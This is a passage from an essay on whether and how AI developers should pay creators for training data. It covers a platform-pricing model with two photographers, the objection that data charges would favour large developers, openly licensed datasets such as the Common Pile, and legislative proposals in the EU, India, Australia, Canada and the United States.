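| H's income after costs | $2,604 | $2,773 | $8,135 |
| Platform's profit | $10,588 | $42,892 | $38,894 |
| Consumer surplus | $9,813 | $6,209 | $281 |
| Total surplus | $23,520 | $51,874 | $54,426 |

Without compensation, L's share of 49 sales at $35.10 each is $516, exactly enough to cover her costs. If the platform raised the price of photographs, she would lose customers and leave with her pictures, which would ruin the AI as a product. The platform therefore keeps the price down so that she can stay in business.

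With compensation, L receives $7,631 from AI revenue before costs, whether or not anyone buys her photographs, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales. It would rather sell AI images, because it keeps $38.50 from each one and only $24.57 from a photograph at the old price. It therefore raises the price of photographs to $62.50, which is more than L's pictures are worth to anybody, and all her customers leave, even though the AI is no better or cheaper than before.

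Total surplus rises by 5% because AI images suit many customers better than the photographs they used to buy. But the platform charges exactly what an AI image is worth, so these customers keep none of the gain, and those who still buy from H pay far more. The platform also earns less than it would without compensation, so in this example it would pay photographers only if the law required it. When photographers have higher costs, it costs the platform more to keep them in business through sales, and it may pay them for data voluntarily.

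Better AI strengthens the effect. If the model were worth another $15 before training on the photographers' work, its images would match H's in quality and nobody would buy photographs. Both photographers' only income would be payments for data.

The result depends mainly on one company selling both the creators' work and the AI's output. The novelist's publisher sets the price of her book and wants it to sell, so OpenAI can't raise that price to send her readers to ChatGPT. A levy on OpenAI would therefore not displace her in this way. A bookseller that also sold AI-written novels, and set the prices of both kinds of book, would fit the economic model much more closely.

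The argument also requires that a photographer who leaves can take her pictures out of the training data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a platform that pays no compensation has less reason to protect sales if it keeps permanent rights to old pictures. The model treats each photographer as indispensable, whereas Shutterstock would hardly notice if one left. The argument could still hold for a large group, since a price that drives out one photographer like L would drive out all the others like her.

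In this example, paying photographers according to how much each contributes to AI quality moves about $2,100 from L to H but doesn't bring back any customers. If L's pictures contribute very little, her share may no longer cover her costs. L regains some sales only if producing a good AI image takes effort that the customer would pay more than about $36 to avoid.

Luo and colleagues treat the photographers' output as fixed and leave open whether people who live on data payments would keep producing. In Chaimanowong's model, by contrast, creators choose whether to make something by hand or generate it with AI, and the AI produces too much on some subjects and too little on others. Paying for the most valuable content increases handmade work and raises the platform's profit, because its customers prefer the greater variety. In both models, the effect of payment depends on how the platform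 makes its money.

### Would charges protect the largest developers?

A common objection to paying for data is that only the largest developers could afford it. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* argues that finding millions of copyright owners and getting their permission is daunting for the richest companies and impossible for smaller ones. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* warns that licensing could leave models trained on scientific literature to a few wealthy institutions. It adds that researchers seldom earn anything directly from their papers, so the fees might go mainly to publishers.

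The objection is strong against flat fees. A contract like Google's with Reddit would have cost MiniMax most of its revenue. A 5% levy would have cost it $2.65 million over nine months, less than 1% of its expenses. The same levy would have cost Anthropic $1.67 billion over the first nine months of 2026. Pasquale and Sun would also charge universities and very small companies little or nothing, and give a discount to developers that have already licensed much of their data.

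Even if the fee scales with revenue, a small developer still has to find the owners and negotiate with them, or pay a broker to do it. A statutory licence solves that problem by giving every developer access to the same works on the same terms. It could even help newcomers, because most of OpenAI's smaller competitors can't currently afford to buy News Corp's archive, as OpenAI can. The objection that paying contributors would entrench large developers therefore applies much more to a learnright without a clearinghouse than to a levy.

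Exemptions also create problems. A large company could give a model away to attract customers to its cloud service and report no revenue from the model. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) notes that strict rules in one country could also favour developers elsewhere. A government can avoid part of that problem by charging for sales in its own market, wherever the developer trained the model.

Small developers could also avoid the charges by using only material that is out of copyright or openly licensed. In 2025 a group including Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of such text. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on it, which performed about as well as older models of the same size trained on unlicensed text with a similar amount of computation. For images, Pasquale and Sun cite researchers who matched the quality of Stable Diffusion 2 with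 3% of the usual data, about 70 million pictures. Roughly that many pictures are available under Creative Commons licences, a standard form of open licence.

These results show that a small developer can build a useful model without paying for data, but they don't show that such a model can compete with GPT-6.2 Astra. The longer of the two Common Pile training runs used two trillion tokens, a fifth of the minimum training tokens OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Openly licensed text also includes few recent novels and little current news. Other models known for careful sourcing don't always meet the same standard. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* describes the open model Olmo as built from highly curated and ethically collected data, but that data includes ordinary web pages whose writers never granted an open licence.

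A good model trained only on openly licensed text would also limit what copyright owners can charge, because developers could use the free text instead. The writers of that text, including Wikipedia's volunteers, would still receive nothing.

### What governments have proposed

The European Parliament has asked for voluntary agreements, although its own economic study favours a compulsory licence. A legal study for the Parliament (Lucchi, 2025) also recommends a statutory right to payment. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, the Parliament's resolution of 10 March 2026 urges the European Commission to make collective licensing easier and require full transparency about training data. If a developer failed to disclose its data, courts would presume that it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. The EU's intellectual property office would manage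 opt-outs.

The resolution isn't law, but such a presumption would strengthen owners' position considerably. The novelist now has to show that a developer used her book, which is hard when the public summaries don't list books. Under the presumption, a developer that kept its data secret would be more likely to lose in court, so it would be willing to pay more for a licence. The Commission was due to begin reviewing the 2019 copyright directive no earlier than June 2026.

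In December 2025 a committee of India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a scheme closer to Peukert's, with a mandatory licence covering all lawfully accessed works. Developers would pay a share of their revenue at a rate set by a government-appointed committee, and a central body would distribute the money. Owners couldn't refuse to license their works. Developers have more reason to accept such a scheme in India than in the United States, because Indian copyright law has no general fair use rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises them to assume that they need a licence to mine protected works.

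Australia and Canada have used laws to make large technology companies negotiate with news publishers. Pasquale and Sun report that the Australian law led to more than 30 agreements with Google and Meta. These laws concern search engines and social media, but a government could use the same approach for AI training. This would mainly help publishers, because people who write on forums have nobody to negotiate for them.

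The American government has sided with the developers. *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice filed a statement on 1 September 2026 in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The department called training extraordinarily transformative and warned that restricting access to data could slow scientific progress and weaken the economy. Judge Stein doesn't have to follow the statement, but if he does and higher courts agree, American developers will have little legal reason to pay for text they can lawfully obtain, and a levy or a learnright would need an act of Congress.
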